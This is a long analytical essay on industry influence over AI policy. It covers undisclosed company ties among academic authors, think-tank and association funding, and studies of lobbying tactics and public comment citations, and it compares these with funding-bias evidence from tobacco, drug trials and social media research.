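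The grantmaker publishes most of these grants in an online database, but an official who read a RAND paper on AI would not necessarily have known to look there. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, so he had a financial interest in a frontier developer as well as a philanthropic interest in making AI safe. None of this shows that RAND's advice was wrong or that its funder influenced it. But people who would ask whether Google had influenced a paper it funded should ask the same about RAND's funder.

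### Company money in think tanks and associations

AI companies' donations to think tanks are harder to add up, because even think tanks that publish donor lists often give only a range for each gift. The disclosure on the Brookings paper about market concentration, for example, doesn't show how much of the technology companies' money, if any, pays for work on AI.

OpenAI's 14 grants for work on its industrial policy ideas were worth up to $100,000 each, so they can't have cost much more than $1.4 million in cash, far less than the Georgetown grant. But Coefficient Giving publishes its grants and the companies mostly don't, so these figures don't show that safety-minded donors outspend the companies on think tanks.

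Associations can lend a company credibility even when no grant is involved. Meta and IBM launched the AI Alliance in 2023 to promote open AI development, and its members include universities such as Cornell and New York University. In late 2025 the alliance ran ads against New York's RAISE Act. The Verge estimated that the ads cost between $17,000 and $25,000, very little by the standards of AI lobbying.

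The sponsor of those ads was public, but a New Yorker who looked up the alliance would have found respected universities among its members and might have assumed that they opposed the bill. A university can join an association to work on software without taking part in its advertising, so unless the alliance polled its members, their names show only that they joined.

### Five professors and their companies

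Academic authors may omit a job or a company, rather than a grant, from their disclosures. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, argues that the evidence for a risk should meet a high standard before policymakers commit to strong measures against it.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that five of the seventeen authors had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not disclose. Joelle Pineau was Meta's vice president of AI research. The other four had co-founded companies: Fei-Fei Li (World Labs), Percy Liang (Together AI), Ion Stoica (Databricks and Anyscale) and Gaël Varoquaux (:probabl).

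None of these ties was hard to find, and people in the field would have known most of them, but a legislative aide would have seen only a list of distinguished academics. Leaving out these ties matters more than leaving out a research grant would, because founders usually own part of their companies. Of the six companies, only Meta is among the leading frontier developers, but new AI rules could affect any of them.

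In October 2024, a new note on the article partly corrected the record by disclosing that "several authors have unlisted affiliations" and that the article reflected only their personal views. The note didn't name the authors or the companies, so readers couldn't learn from it that one author was a Meta executive. Casper and colleagues therefore rightly still counted the conflicts as undisclosed.

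Casper and colleagues have less evidence for calling the ties "conveniently hidden". Professors often list only their university out of habit, and nothing in the article shows that these five meant to mislead anyone. Casper and colleagues found no undisclosed company ties among the other twelve authors, who agreed to the same text. The article also called for incident reporting and monitoring of AI, though Casper and colleagues complain that it gave regulators no particular role in either.

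Their larger worry is that demands for more evidence can become a way to delay regulation indefinitely. They print three quotations with the subjects blanked out and invite readers to guess the source of each. One is from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and one from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed California's SB 1047. The quotations are hard to tell apart, which is a good reason to ask who is demanding more evidence. But the similarity doesn't show whether the demand is justified, because people also ask for more evidence when the evidence really is thin.

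Fei-Fei Li's case shows why the omission could matter, but also why readers shouldn't infer too much from it. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he chose her to help lead a group of experts to advise California on frontier AI. The group's report influenced SB 53, which put new duties on developers. Having her own company, World Labs, evidently didn't make her oppose all regulation, although SB 53 applies only to much larger developers.

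### When the funder controls the content

Control is the hardest of the three problems to detect because the evidence is usually in contracts and private messages. The influencer scripts are an exception because someone showed them to a reporter.

Disclosure doesn't remove the problem. Even if everyone knows that OpenAI funded a paper through its Economic Research Exchange, the authors still have to go through the company's review before they publish. The California coalition's organizers wrote its principles before asking groups to endorse them, so the fourteen names on a website did not represent fourteen independent judgments about what the law should say. The Standard found the principles vague and fairly uncontroversial, which would have made them easy to sign.

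Common Sense Media discloses its financial ties to AI companies. Its Youth AI Safety Institute, which tests AI products and sets standards for them, lists Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest among its funders. Common Sense Media says the institute alone is responsible for its standards, research and evaluations, but outsiders can't confirm this without seeing the grant agreements.

They can look at how the organization has treated a corporate partner in the past. Common Sense Media (2024) announced a partnership with OpenAI in January of that year to work on AI guidelines and educational materials. The partnership plainly didn't stop it from sponsoring a bill in 2025 that OpenAI's lobbyists fought, and then filing an initiative that OpenAI tried to defeat. But in January 2026 the group negotiated the merged initiative with OpenAI without the other child safety groups that had been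 its allies, and CITED's John Bennett told KQED that this was the first thing that alarmed him.

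## Interviews, coded news reports and counts of cited evidence

Much of the evidence about AI lobbying comes from single cases, and reporters tend to pick cases where something looks wrong. Three groups of researchers have looked for broader patterns by interviewing experts, coding news articles and counting the sources people cite in comments to federal agencies.

### What the experts said

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each. Two were with congressional staffers, one current and one former, five with academics and other researchers, and six with people at American think tanks, an advocacy group and a foundation. The other four were with experts in the European Union and Britain. The team didn't contact anyone who then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

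Each interviewee saw a table of ways an industry can influence policy. The interviewer then asked which mattered most in AI policy at the time and whether any were missing.

| Channel | Interviews that named it | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Influencing which problems and solutions officials consider |
| Advocacy | 13 | Making a case to officials, for example in meetings or at dinners |
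| Academic capture | 10 | Influencing researchers, who then influence officials |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding or selecting information about AI systems |
| Status | 7 | Benefiting from officials' respect for technical experts and famous executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Influencing journalists, for example through sponsored content |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Giving money, or favors such as speaking invitations |
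| Information overload | 1 | Sending officials more than they can assess |

Companies can start shaping the agenda long before there is a bill. Interviewees described companies telling policymakers that regulation would help China win an AI race, running workshops on which harms matter most, and announcing voluntary safety policies that could become the model for later rules. The former congressional staffer said that companies like to fight in the "technical weeds", and compared this to arguing with the military about strategy using the military's own statistics. An official can lose that kind of argument even if every statistic is correct. A company data report could easily start one, because the company chooses what to measure.

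Advocacy was the most familiar channel. One researcher said that elected officials more or less have to meet lobbyists because refusing looks like a snub. Trade associations can make advocacy more effective by presenting a position as an industry consensus, even if a few large members decided it.

Companies can capture academia without anyone changing a conclusion for money, by finding researchers who already agree with them and giving them a professorship, a seat on an advisory board or time off from teaching. Universities also depend on companies for the computing power that research on large models needs. An AI ethics researcher recalled asking a group of strong critics of corporate influence at a conference how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and finding that a large share had.

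Information management mostly meant keeping things secret. Interviewees said that OpenAI had published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and that companies wouldn't reveal what was in their training data. One also described companies sharing hand-picked examples of responsible use to make regulation seem less necessary.

### What expert opinion can establish

The interviews are good evidence that these channels exist but poor evidence of how much each one matters. Many of the experts had seen the channels in use and could explain how they worked. But the count of 15 for agenda-setting is only the number of interviews in which it came up, so a channel that everyone has noticed will score higher than a powerful one that few people see. Several interviewees described public relations campaigns but couldn't say how well they had worked.

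The method may also have raised some of the numbers. People who see a list of tactics will probably name more than people who have to think of their own. Wei and colleagues found some interviewees through people they knew, so several may have heard the same stories. Excluding current company staff avoided much spin but also left out the people who know most about what the companies do. Many of the interviewees work for organizations that compete with companies for officials' attention.

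Some interview answers are out of date. In early 2024, one think tank executive said AI companies weren't trying to use regulation to keep out competitors, because they had yet to turn their products into a successful business. That reason is much weaker now. Another expert said regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars, which is a more durable reason.

The study's funding is also unclear. The lead author was a fellow at RAND, and the paper attributes the funding to "gifts from RAND supporters". Readers can't tell from this whether any of the supporters had a stake in AI regulation.

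### Turning news stories into numbers

Birhane and colleagues studied which tactics appear in news about AI regulation. Seven experts met weekly for about ten months to discuss recent articles. From these discussions, and from research on capture by industries such as tobacco, oil and pharmaceuticals, the team listed 27 "mechanisms" in five categories.

| Category | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
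| Direct influence on policy | 4 | Lobbying, private meetings, political contributions |
| Conflicting involvement | 3 | Officials who move to or from industry, or who own part of a company they oversee |
| Market influence | 4 | Setting standards without outsiders, recruiting small firms to oppose a rule |
| Elusion of law | 6 | Ignoring or misreading existing laws, retaliating against whistleblowers |
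| Epistemic and discourse influence | 10 | Funding research, hyping technology, playing down risks |

Two team members read each of 100 articles separately, marked the mechanisms they saw and copied out the supporting passages. The mechanisms they marked matched exactly in only 21 articles, overlapped partly in 44 and did not overlap at all in 35. They then discussed every disagreement and kept only the labels both accepted, which left 249 instances.

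Discussion is a reasonable way to catch a passage that one reader missed, but it can't show that another team would have reached the same 249. In one case, one reader had labeled a partnership between the French developer Mistral and a German defense startup as economic coercion of the government, and the other hadn't. The two readers dropped the label after deciding that coercion required an explicit threat.

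Identifying some of the mechanisms also depends heavily on the reader's opinions. A company is "playing victim" if it complains publicly that rules are unfair, even though they might be. The reader has to decide that a public benefit the company claims isn't real before marking a "conflation of public and private interest".

The team also recorded the arguments that accompanied the tactics, and found 49 articles with at least one. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation, in 16 articles, and that it is red tape, in 15. Some regulation does stifle innovation, and the team did not test whether the companies were right in any particular case.

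The 249 instances are therefore reported tactics, not cases of capture. Birhane and colleagues write that their study "does not seek to quantify the extent to which capture occurs" and that it can't link the tactics to regulatory outcomes. But in their conclusion they write that the findings show the "breadth and depth of regulatory capture". The study supports a claim about breadth, in the sense that the press has reported many different tactics, but it doesn't measure depth.

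### How the choice of articles affected the results

The team drew 25 of the 100 articles at random from a pool of 100 that its members had shared in a private forum. It took the other 75 from Reuters, which it chose as a highly rated and factual source, after a search that began with 24,629 results.

| | 25 articles shared by experts | 75 Reuters articles |
|---|---|---|
| Instances of mechanisms | 79 | 170 |
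| Instances per article | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Articles with no mechanism | 0 | 11 |
| Articles that mention lobbying as a mechanism | 40% | 3% |
| Articles with a "revolving door" between government and industry | 24% | 5% |

Lobbying was common in the articles that experts shared and almost absent from the Reuters sample. Neither percentage is an estimate of how much lobbying took place. The experts chose articles because they were about regulation and capture, so most were likely to contain tactics. Most lobbying does not become public, so Reuters cannot report it.

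The team took its Reuters articles from three periods (October 2023 to February 2024, April to June 2024, and January to March 2025) around the EU's final negotiations on the AI Act and the global AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The articles therefore don't cover the last months of the fight over California's SB 1047, the passage of the state laws that followed, or nearly all of the spending on the 2026 elections. Stories about summits are also likely to contain many speeches and few details of bills, which would overrepresent mechanisms related to public debate.

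The search terms probably affected the results too. A Reuters article stayed in the sample only if its headline contained at least one word from a list. The list included "antitrust", "regulat-" and the names of several large companies, but not "lobbying" or "bill". This could help explain why ignoring or misreading the law, including antitrust law, was the most common kind of behavior apart from attempts to influence public debate.

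The number of mechanisms per Reuters article rose from about two in the earlier periods to about three in early 2025. Companies may have become more aggressive, or the Paris summit may have given reporters more to write about. In a summary on their laboratory's website, Birhane and colleagues describe all 100 articles as coming from around the four events, which hides the difference between the samples.

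### Who cites evidence in public comments

Tran and colleagues examined what organizations put in writing to the government. They collected 40 dockets on AI from 10 federal agencies. A docket is an agency's file on a proposed rule or a request for information, and the team kept only those to which the agency had later responded, for example with a report or guidance. The dockets had drawn 13,698 comments. After removing comments shorter than two pages, mass mailings and files they couldn't read, the researchers had 2,664 left. (One of their statistical models lists only 26 dockets for these comments, so the others may have contributed none.)

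A language model then extracted the citations. The researchers checked its output against 101 hand-annotated comments, and it scored between 0.81 and 0.86, where 1 is perfect. More than half of the 26,540 citations they classified were to websites, and about a fifth were to research articles.

The table shows how many citations each group supplied for every one from a business, in comments of equal length.

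| Commenter | All citations | Research articles |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | About 8 |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1 (could be chance) |
| Businesses | 1 | 1 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 |

This is evidence against information capture in Wagner's sense, at least through comments alone. If companies were flooding agencies with technical material, businesses should have supplied more research than other groups, but they supplied much less. Tran and colleagues therefore found little support for the idea, though they note that industry has large advantages in lobbying, testimony and the media.

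The result is weaker than it looks, partly because it is adjusted for length. That adjustment makes sense for comparing how groups argue, but agency staff have to read the whole comment, and 80 pages from a company with few footnotes can take them longer than five heavily footnoted pages from a professor. The researchers also left out extra attachments such as appended reports, where Wagner would expect to find much of the flood. This probably made little difference, since only 165 submissions had more than one attachment and many of the extras were duplicates.

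Citation counts also miss the kind of evidence that companies are best placed to provide. A developer may describe its own test results in a comment, which the agency couldn't get anywhere else, without citing anything. In a survey that the paper mentions, 115 former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. Wagner was also writing about binding rules, and many of the AI dockets have not led to any.

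### Why "business" doesn't mean frontier developers

The researchers sorted organizations by the industry codes that the government uses for economic statistics. The largest group, "Business/industry", had 709 organizations and included all kinds of companies that commented on AI. Some of them probably sell medical products, since the instructions for the language model use a Food and Drug Administration docket as an example. The handful of companies that train frontier models could barely change the group's average, so the figures for businesses would look about the same whether OpenAI's or Google's comments cited a lot of research or none.

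Frontier developers can also comment through their trade associations, which the study counts separately. In comments of equal length, the associations cited legal sources 3.3 times as often as businesses did. A company that leaves the legal argument to its association will therefore look less prepared in these data than it is.

Tran and colleagues think that businesses' thin citations conflict with the industry's calls for "evidence-based policymaking", which they suspect can be a way to delay regulation. But the firms that wrote the comments are not necessarily those that made the calls. Showing hypocrisy would require comparing a company's comments with its own calls for evidence.

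A citation count also can't show whether an agency paid attention. The best evidence on that comes from environmental regulation. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, compared the proposed and final versions of EPA rules from 2010 to 2022, one requirement at a time. The agency revised 69 percent of the requirements that at least five commenters had addressed and 51.5 percent of the others.

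The gap was smaller among requirements in the same rule, where it could have been due to chance. Most of the revised requirements had drawn no comment, and whether commenters supported or opposed a requirement made no clear difference. Some rules may both attract many comments and change a lot, perhaps because they are controversial, so a change that follows a company's comment doesn't by itself show that the company caused it.

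### Citing one's own work

Organizations of every kind cited themselves. Of 779 commenters, 55.8 percent did so at least once, counting links to their own websites as well as their research. But 38 commenters made 2,093 of the 3,817 self-citations, or 54.8 percent. They were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations or coalitions.

Tran and colleagues expected businesses to cite themselves most, because an earlier study of public health consultations found this in the food industry. They found no reliable difference between types of organization, so if a few persistent organizations are trying to fill the record with their own evidence, they are not all on one side.

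A narrower comparison covers only research, including preprints, and it is less flattering to businesses.

| | Businesses | Civil society groups | Universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research works cited | 748 | 1,302 | 1,146 |
| Their own research | 117 | 179 | 462 |
| Their own preprints | 75 | 87 | 178 |
| Preprints as a share of their own research | 64.1% | 48.6% | 38.5% |
| Their own preprints as a share of all research cited | 10.0% | 6.7% | 15.5% |

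When businesses cited their own research, nearly two-thirds of it had not been peer reviewed. A preprint may also lack the funding statement that a journal would require. The figure is easy to misuse because it comes from only 117 citations and because, as the last row shows, universities cited their own unreviewed work to officials more often than businesses did. The paper's discussion section wrongly describes businesses as the group that refers most often to its own research. Universities did so in 40.3 percent of their research citations, compared with 15.6 percent for businesses.

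Preprints made up 41.9 percent of all citations to research (1,867 of 4,451). The differences in this share between types of commenter were small enough to be due to chance. Of the 921 different preprints commenters cited, 401 later appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference, and some of the newer ones may still do so.

### Preprints in policy documents

Tran and colleagues write that their 41.9 percent nearly matches a finding by Simon Suh and Daniene Byrne that citation of preprints in "AI policy documents" rose from 5 percent in 2015 to 40 percent in 2024. This comparison is probably mistaken. In a closely related study, *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research* (2025), Suh, Bang and Han counted academic papers that matched the keywords "AI" and "policy", and they state that their analysis doesn't focus on government documents.

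In that study, the share of American papers that cited at least one preprint from arXiv rose from 2.8 percent in 2015 to 50.4 percent in 2023, then fell to 37.8 percent in 2024. In Europe it rose from 4.8 to 38.4 percent between 2015 and 2024, and in South Korea from zero to 42.2 percent. A paper with one preprint among a hundred references counts in full toward these figures but would add almost nothing to a share of all citations, so the two percentages measure different things even if they are close.

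Suh and colleagues name some official documents that cite preprints, including the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. But they didn't count how often official documents cite preprints, so none of these figures measures how much governments themselves rely on unreviewed AI research.

### Issue advocates and honest brokers

Tran and colleagues interpret their results using three roles that the political scientist Roger Pielke described for experts in politics. The issue advocate argues for one policy, the honest broker widens the range of policies to choose from, and the science arbiter answers officials' factual questions without recommending anything. Pielke explains in *Making sense of science in policy and politics* that these are ideal types, so real people will rarely fit one exactly.

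Advocates can also present themselves as neutral, for example by publishing a data report on a question they chose because it helps the case for a policy, without mentioning that policy.

Tran and colleagues classify civil society groups as honest brokers because they cited every type of evidence two to three times as often as businesses. They place universities and government bodies nearer to science arbiters and call businesses issue advocates. This classification is the least convincing part of the study, because a company that cites two sources could give a fairer account of the policy options than a group that cites fifty in support of a ban. The researchers admit that their data don't record which policies a comment supported or why its author cited anything. A nonprofit that campaigns for binding rules is an issue advocate by Pielke's definition, regardless of how many sources it cites.

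### Where the studies agree and clash

The interviews and the news articles both suggest that industry influence takes many forms and that much of it consists of framing the debate. The same arguments about innovation and national competition appear in both. This agreement is some evidence for the findings, but the studies aren't fully independent. Both teams started from the academic literature on capture, and Birhane and colleagues drew on the interview study when they reviewed earlier work, so the two teams were likely to look for, and find, some of the same tactics.

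Experts named lobbying in 13 of 17 interviews, but it appeared in only 3 percent of the Reuters articles. The interviews are more believable here, because companies' own filings show millions of dollars of lobbying in the same years. The Reuters figure reflects what makes the news more than how much companies lobby.

Businesses cited little evidence in their public comments, although the other two studies suggest they have a lot of influence. These findings can be consistent, because the experts never claimed that companies were overwhelming agencies with research. Only one of the 17 interviews raised information overload, and the expert's example was the many industry comments on a federal framework for managing AI risks. Experts in nine interviews described companies managing information, mostly by withholding it. Companies that withhold evidence would be expected to cite little of it,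 but so would companies that have little evidence or save their best arguments for private meetings. It isn't possible to tell from a citation count which explanation is right.

None of the three teams traced a tactic to a change in the text of an AI rule. Carpenter and Moss would require that evidence before calling the tactic capture. Anthropic's letters on SB 1047 come closer to providing it, but the public would still have to decide whether the changes made the bill worse.

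## Whether funding changes findings and whether readers correct for it

Company money would do little harm to policy if it didn't change researchers' findings, or if readers corrected for it accurately. Researchers have tested both possibilities, but mostly on tobacco, medicines and social media rather than AI policy.

### Company ties in social media research

Social media is the closest of these fields to AI, because some of the same companies are involved and control much of the data. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for authors who, within the journal's disclosure period of three to five years, had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received funding from one of them, or collaborated with its employees.

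| What the search found | Share of the 295 papers |
|---|---|
| An author employed by industry | 8% |
| A formal declaration of competing interests | 13% |
| Any sign of a company tie in the article | 20% |
| A disclosable tie in the article or public records | 49% |

Fewer than half of the papers with a tie disclosed it. Even among the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 percent had a tie.

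The true share of papers with ties is probably higher than 49 percent. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared journal editors' CVs with public records and found that the records included only 14 percent of the years in which a company had funded those editors. But the share of papers that a company could have influenced may well be lower. A paper counts if even one author has a tie, and the most common kind of tie was a past collaboration, which doesn't necessarily make an author feel obliged to the company.

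The ties were also concentrated. Only 21 percent of the 1,210 authors had one, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79 percent of the years of company funding and collaboration. Authors with six or more papers in the sample almost always had a tie. This may be because companies seek out prominent scientists or because access to company data helps scientists become prominent, but the study can't distinguish between the two.

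Editors and reviewers had ties too. About a third of the papers with an academic editor had one with a tie to industry, and none of the published papers disclosed it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that only one paper in five had no industry ties among its authors, editors or reviewers. This estimate is less reliable than the others because it assumes that anonymous reviewers resemble the 82 who agreed to be named.

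Papers with company ties received about twice as much attention as the rest, including more citations from other researchers and more references in policy documents. Possible reasons include better data, company publicity and the authors' fame.

### Ties, topics and citations

"The Grey Hoodie Project", a 2021 paper by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, compares large technology companies to the tobacco industry and raises concerns about academic integrity. But a count of ties to companies can't show that a company changed anyone's findings, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues did not compare the conclusions of papers with and without such ties.

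Ties to companies were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation, which often tested users' reactions to false headlines, and unusually rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves. This could be because companies preferred to fund research that blames users rather than products, or because they funded scientists who were already interested in users, without changing anyone's mind. Either way, lawmakers would end up with more evidence about users.

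For *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), Gnewuch, Ruas and two co-authors collected 49,811 AI papers from ten leading conferences and used the acknowledgments to identify who had funded each one. Between 2018 and 2022, companies funded about 10 percent of the papers.

| Funding | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 4,801 | 86 | 304 |
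| Public or nonprofit | 25,190 | 44 | 171 |
| None identified | 19,820 | 10 | 49 |

The medians are the most useful result. Gnewuch and Ruas also report that 12 percent of industry-funded papers had a high citation impact, against 4 percent of those with other funding, but this comparison is misleading because their method favors small groups, and the industry-funded group was by far the smallest. They divided each group's h-index, the largest number *h* such that *h* papers have at least *h* citations each, by its number of papers. Suppose a group of 100 papers has an h-index of 20. Adding another 100 papers with the same citation counts would give the group at least 40 papers with 20 or more citations, but probably not 40 papers with 40 or more. The h-index would not double, so the percentage would fall even though the papers were no worse.

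Gnewuch and Ruas also say that funding type accounts for 13.3 percent of the variation in citations. They seem to have misread a correlation of 0.133, which would account for less than 2 percent. They describe industry-funded research as more insular, but by their own measure the other two groups favored papers with their own type of funding more strongly.

These are mostly technical papers, and high citation counts can have innocent causes. For example, Meta researchers' paper on PyTorch gets cited because many people use PyTorch. On a topic closer to policy, Gnewuch and Ruas mention an earlier finding that 59 percent of papers on the ethical and social implications of AI in leading journals had at least one author with financial ties to Big Tech. That figure also counts ties and doesn't show what the papers concluded.

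### Tobacco reviews

Researchers have compared the conclusions of published articles in some older fields. For *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) collected 106 reviews, published from 1980 to 1995, of the evidence on whether passive smoking is harmful. Thirty-nine concluded that it was not, and authors with tobacco industry ties wrote 29 of those.

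Barnes and Bero then took into account each article's quality, topic, year and peer-review status. The only factor associated with concluding that passive smoking was harmless was an author's tie to the tobacco industry, with an odds ratio of 88.4.

The 88.4 figure compares odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so it doesn't mean that authors with ties were 88 times as likely to reach that conclusion. If 10 percent of independent reviews found no harm, the odds would be 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 88.4 gives nearly 10 to 1, or a chance of about 91 percent. Authors with ties would then still be about nine times as likely to find no harm. The estimate is imprecise because the sample was small, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 16.4 to 476.5.

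The industry could have produced this pattern without changing anyone's opinion. Barnes and Bero counted authors as affiliated if they had received tobacco money or taken part in industry-sponsored activities. A company looking for speakers would naturally have invited scientists who already doubted that passive smoking was harmful. But a lawmaker who counted the reviews on each side would have been misled whether the industry had changed the authors' opinions or chosen authors who already agreed with it.

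### Drug and device trials

The largest body of evidence comes from medicine. A 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, combines 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

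Lundh and colleagues use risk ratios, which compare percentages directly.

| Outcome | Risk ratio, sponsored against other studies | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favor the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Overall conclusions favor the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Results on harms favor the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

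A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 60 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 76 of every 100 sponsored studies would. The review rates this evidence as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality. The figure for harms comes from only four papers and is too uncertain to be much use.

In sponsored studies, the conclusions agreed with the results less often (last row), so someone who read only the conclusions was more likely to be misled. A congressional aide who reads only the summary of a company's report could be misled in the same way.

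Odds ratios and risk ratios can make the same data look quite different. Siena and colleagues (2023), in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, looked at 409 trials with at least some industry funding. The results favored the sponsor in 279 of the 303 trials funded only by industry (92 percent) and in 85 of the 106 with mixed funding (80 percent). Favorable results were therefore about 1.15 times as likely in the industry-only trials, which is the risk ratio. The odds ratio is 2.9, which could be misread as nearly three times as likely.

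Small studies can also miss an effect of funding. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* reviewed 67 trials of infant formula with added probiotics or similar ingredients and found no significant link between funding source and a trial's conclusions. But 32 of the 40 industry-funded trials reached positive conclusions (80 percent), compared with 7 of the 11 trials with other known funding (64 percent). The risk ratio is about 1.26, close to the Cochrane figures. With only 11 trials in one group, the review couldn't have reliably detected an effect of that size.

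Poor methods don't seem to explain the Cochrane results. Cochrane found no difference between sponsored and other studies on most standard checks for bias, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments. Sponsored studies had better blinding, which keeps people from knowing who received which treatment.

Companies could have got more favorable results by comparing their drug with a weak alternative or by not publishing disappointing trials. A more innocent explanation is that companies pay for large trials mainly when earlier tests suggest a drug will work, while public funders may take on more doubtful ideas. Lundh and colleagues write that sponsorship "leads to" more favorable results, but this claim is too strong for their evidence, because nobody assigned sponsors to trials at random.

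### What carries over to AI policy papers

None of these studies compares the conclusions of company-funded and independent research on AI policy. Such a comparison would be harder than in medicine, where most clinical trial reports name their funders and many trials address similar questions, so analysts can sort the trials by funder and combine their results. AI policy papers often neither name their funders nor address similar questions.

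A favorable conclusion is also harder to define in AI research. A drug company wants its drug to work, but a forecast of large job losses could help or hurt an AI company. A fair comparison would need many papers on one narrow question, such as whether AI has raised unemployment so far, and agreement on which answer each funder would prefer.

The tobacco reviews resemble AI policy papers more than drug trials do, because reviewers and policy writers both choose which evidence to include and how much weight to give it. But tobacco is an extreme case, and an odds ratio of 88 would be a poor guess for AI. The medical figures are probably a better starting point, though they could also be too high or too low.

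One reason they could be too low is that companies hold the data. Outsiders had access to the data for only 5 of the 409 medical trials that Siena and colleagues studied, but full protocols were available for 359 and statistical analysis plans for 336. Readers could use these to check whether the researchers had measured what they planned to measure. A company that studies its own chatbot's users doesn't have to publish a plan first, and it can try several ways of measuring something before choosing one.

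In their 2025 paper on technology research, Bak-Coleman and colleagues give an example of how much the choice of statistical standard can matter. Meta researchers studying Facebook's benefits for well-being counted a result as significant if its p-value, a measure of how easily chance could explain it, was below 0.1. A later collaboration on the 2020 election used a stricter standard that corrected for the number of outcomes tested. It found a 2.6 percent reduction in votes for Trump among people who stopped using Facebook. The corrected value was 0.076, so the researchers did not count the result as significant, though it would have passed the test used in the well-being study. Correcting for many outcomes is good practice, so this doesn't prove that anyone chose a standard to suit Meta. But a reader who saw only the two conclusions could have concluded that Facebook benefits well-being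 and doesn't affect votes.

AI companies also have more control than drug makers over who can do the research. Once a drug is on sale, a university hospital can test it without the maker's permission. An economist who wants to know how millions of people use ChatGPT at work needs OpenAI's records or a much rougher substitute.

### Doctors who saw a funding statement

In 2012, Kesselheim and colleagues asked 269 internists to read summaries of clinical trials of three made-up drugs. The summaries varied in the quality of the trial and in what they disclosed about its funding. The doctors thought less of industry-funded trials regardless of quality. This suggests that readers correct for funding when it is disclosed, and perhaps overcorrect, since they discounted even the rigorous trials.

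But the doctors knew that the study was about funding disclosure, according to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012). In two European experiments where doctors didn't know that disclosure was being studied, it had little or no detectable effect.

Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, gave each of 354 French general practitioners a summary adapted from one of 75 real industry-funded trials with favorable conclusions. A third of the doctors saw no funding information, a third saw the funder's name, and a third saw both the funder's name and the authors' conflicts of interest. Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, sent Dutch psychiatrists a survey with a summary of an imaginary antipsychotic trial, and 395 completed it. Some versions of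 the summary named a drug company as the funder and the second author as its consultant.

| Experiment | Disclosure | Change in confidence or credibility (scale up to 10) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| French general practitioners | Funder only | +0.2 | −0.6 to 1.0 |
| French general practitioners | Funder and authors' conflicts | −0.4 | −1.3 to 0.4 |
| Dutch psychiatrists | Funder and one author's conflict | −0.12 | About half a point or less either way |

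The French team set out to detect a large effect, so they can't rule out a modest one. The Dutch result is more precise but strange, because the same psychiatrists were suspicious of drug companies in general. On average, they rated their agreement that a company could influence study results at 8 out of 10, yet they didn't apply that suspicion to the summary in front of them.

The doctors may have assumed a company had paid even when the summary didn't mention it, in which case they learned nothing new from the disclosure. Or they may not have thought about the funding statement, since nobody had asked them to. The psychiatrists did find the trial 0.8 points less credible when it favored the new drug, which is sensible if they suspected that companies publish their successes more often than their failures.

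None of these experiments tested legislative aides. Aides are probably more like the European doctors, because nobody tells them before they open a report that they are in a study of funding. But they deal with lobbyists in their jobs, so they may be quicker to ask who paid for a report.

### Economists and company data

The most relevant survey experiment is about economics, a field whose papers lawmakers use. In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (2025), Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues surveyed economists and a representative sample of the American public. Respondents rated their trust in a research finding, learned that the author had a conflict of interest, and rated their trust again. It fell by 28 percent on average. Barrios and colleagues also estimate that a paper with a conflict of interest is worth 39 percent less to readers than one without.

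The terms on which a company shared its data mattered even more. Chicago Booth's *Conflicts of Interest Erode Trust in Research* reports that trust in the conclusions fell by about half when a disclosure revealed that the data provider had the right to review the results, and rose by 12 percent when it revealed that the provider had waived that right. Of all the experiments, this one most closely resembles OpenAI's Economic Research Exchange. If outside economists disclosed that OpenAI had reviewed their papers, the papers could lose much of their credibility. OpenAI could avoid this by limiting its review to privacy and confidentiality, which the researchers could then disclose.

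These effects may be larger than in real life. People who give a rating, learn about a conflict of interest, and then have to give another rating can easily guess what the researchers are interested in. Barrios and colleagues seem to have recognized the problem. In January 2026 they added a plan to compare separate groups of people, according to the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record the designs of their experiments.

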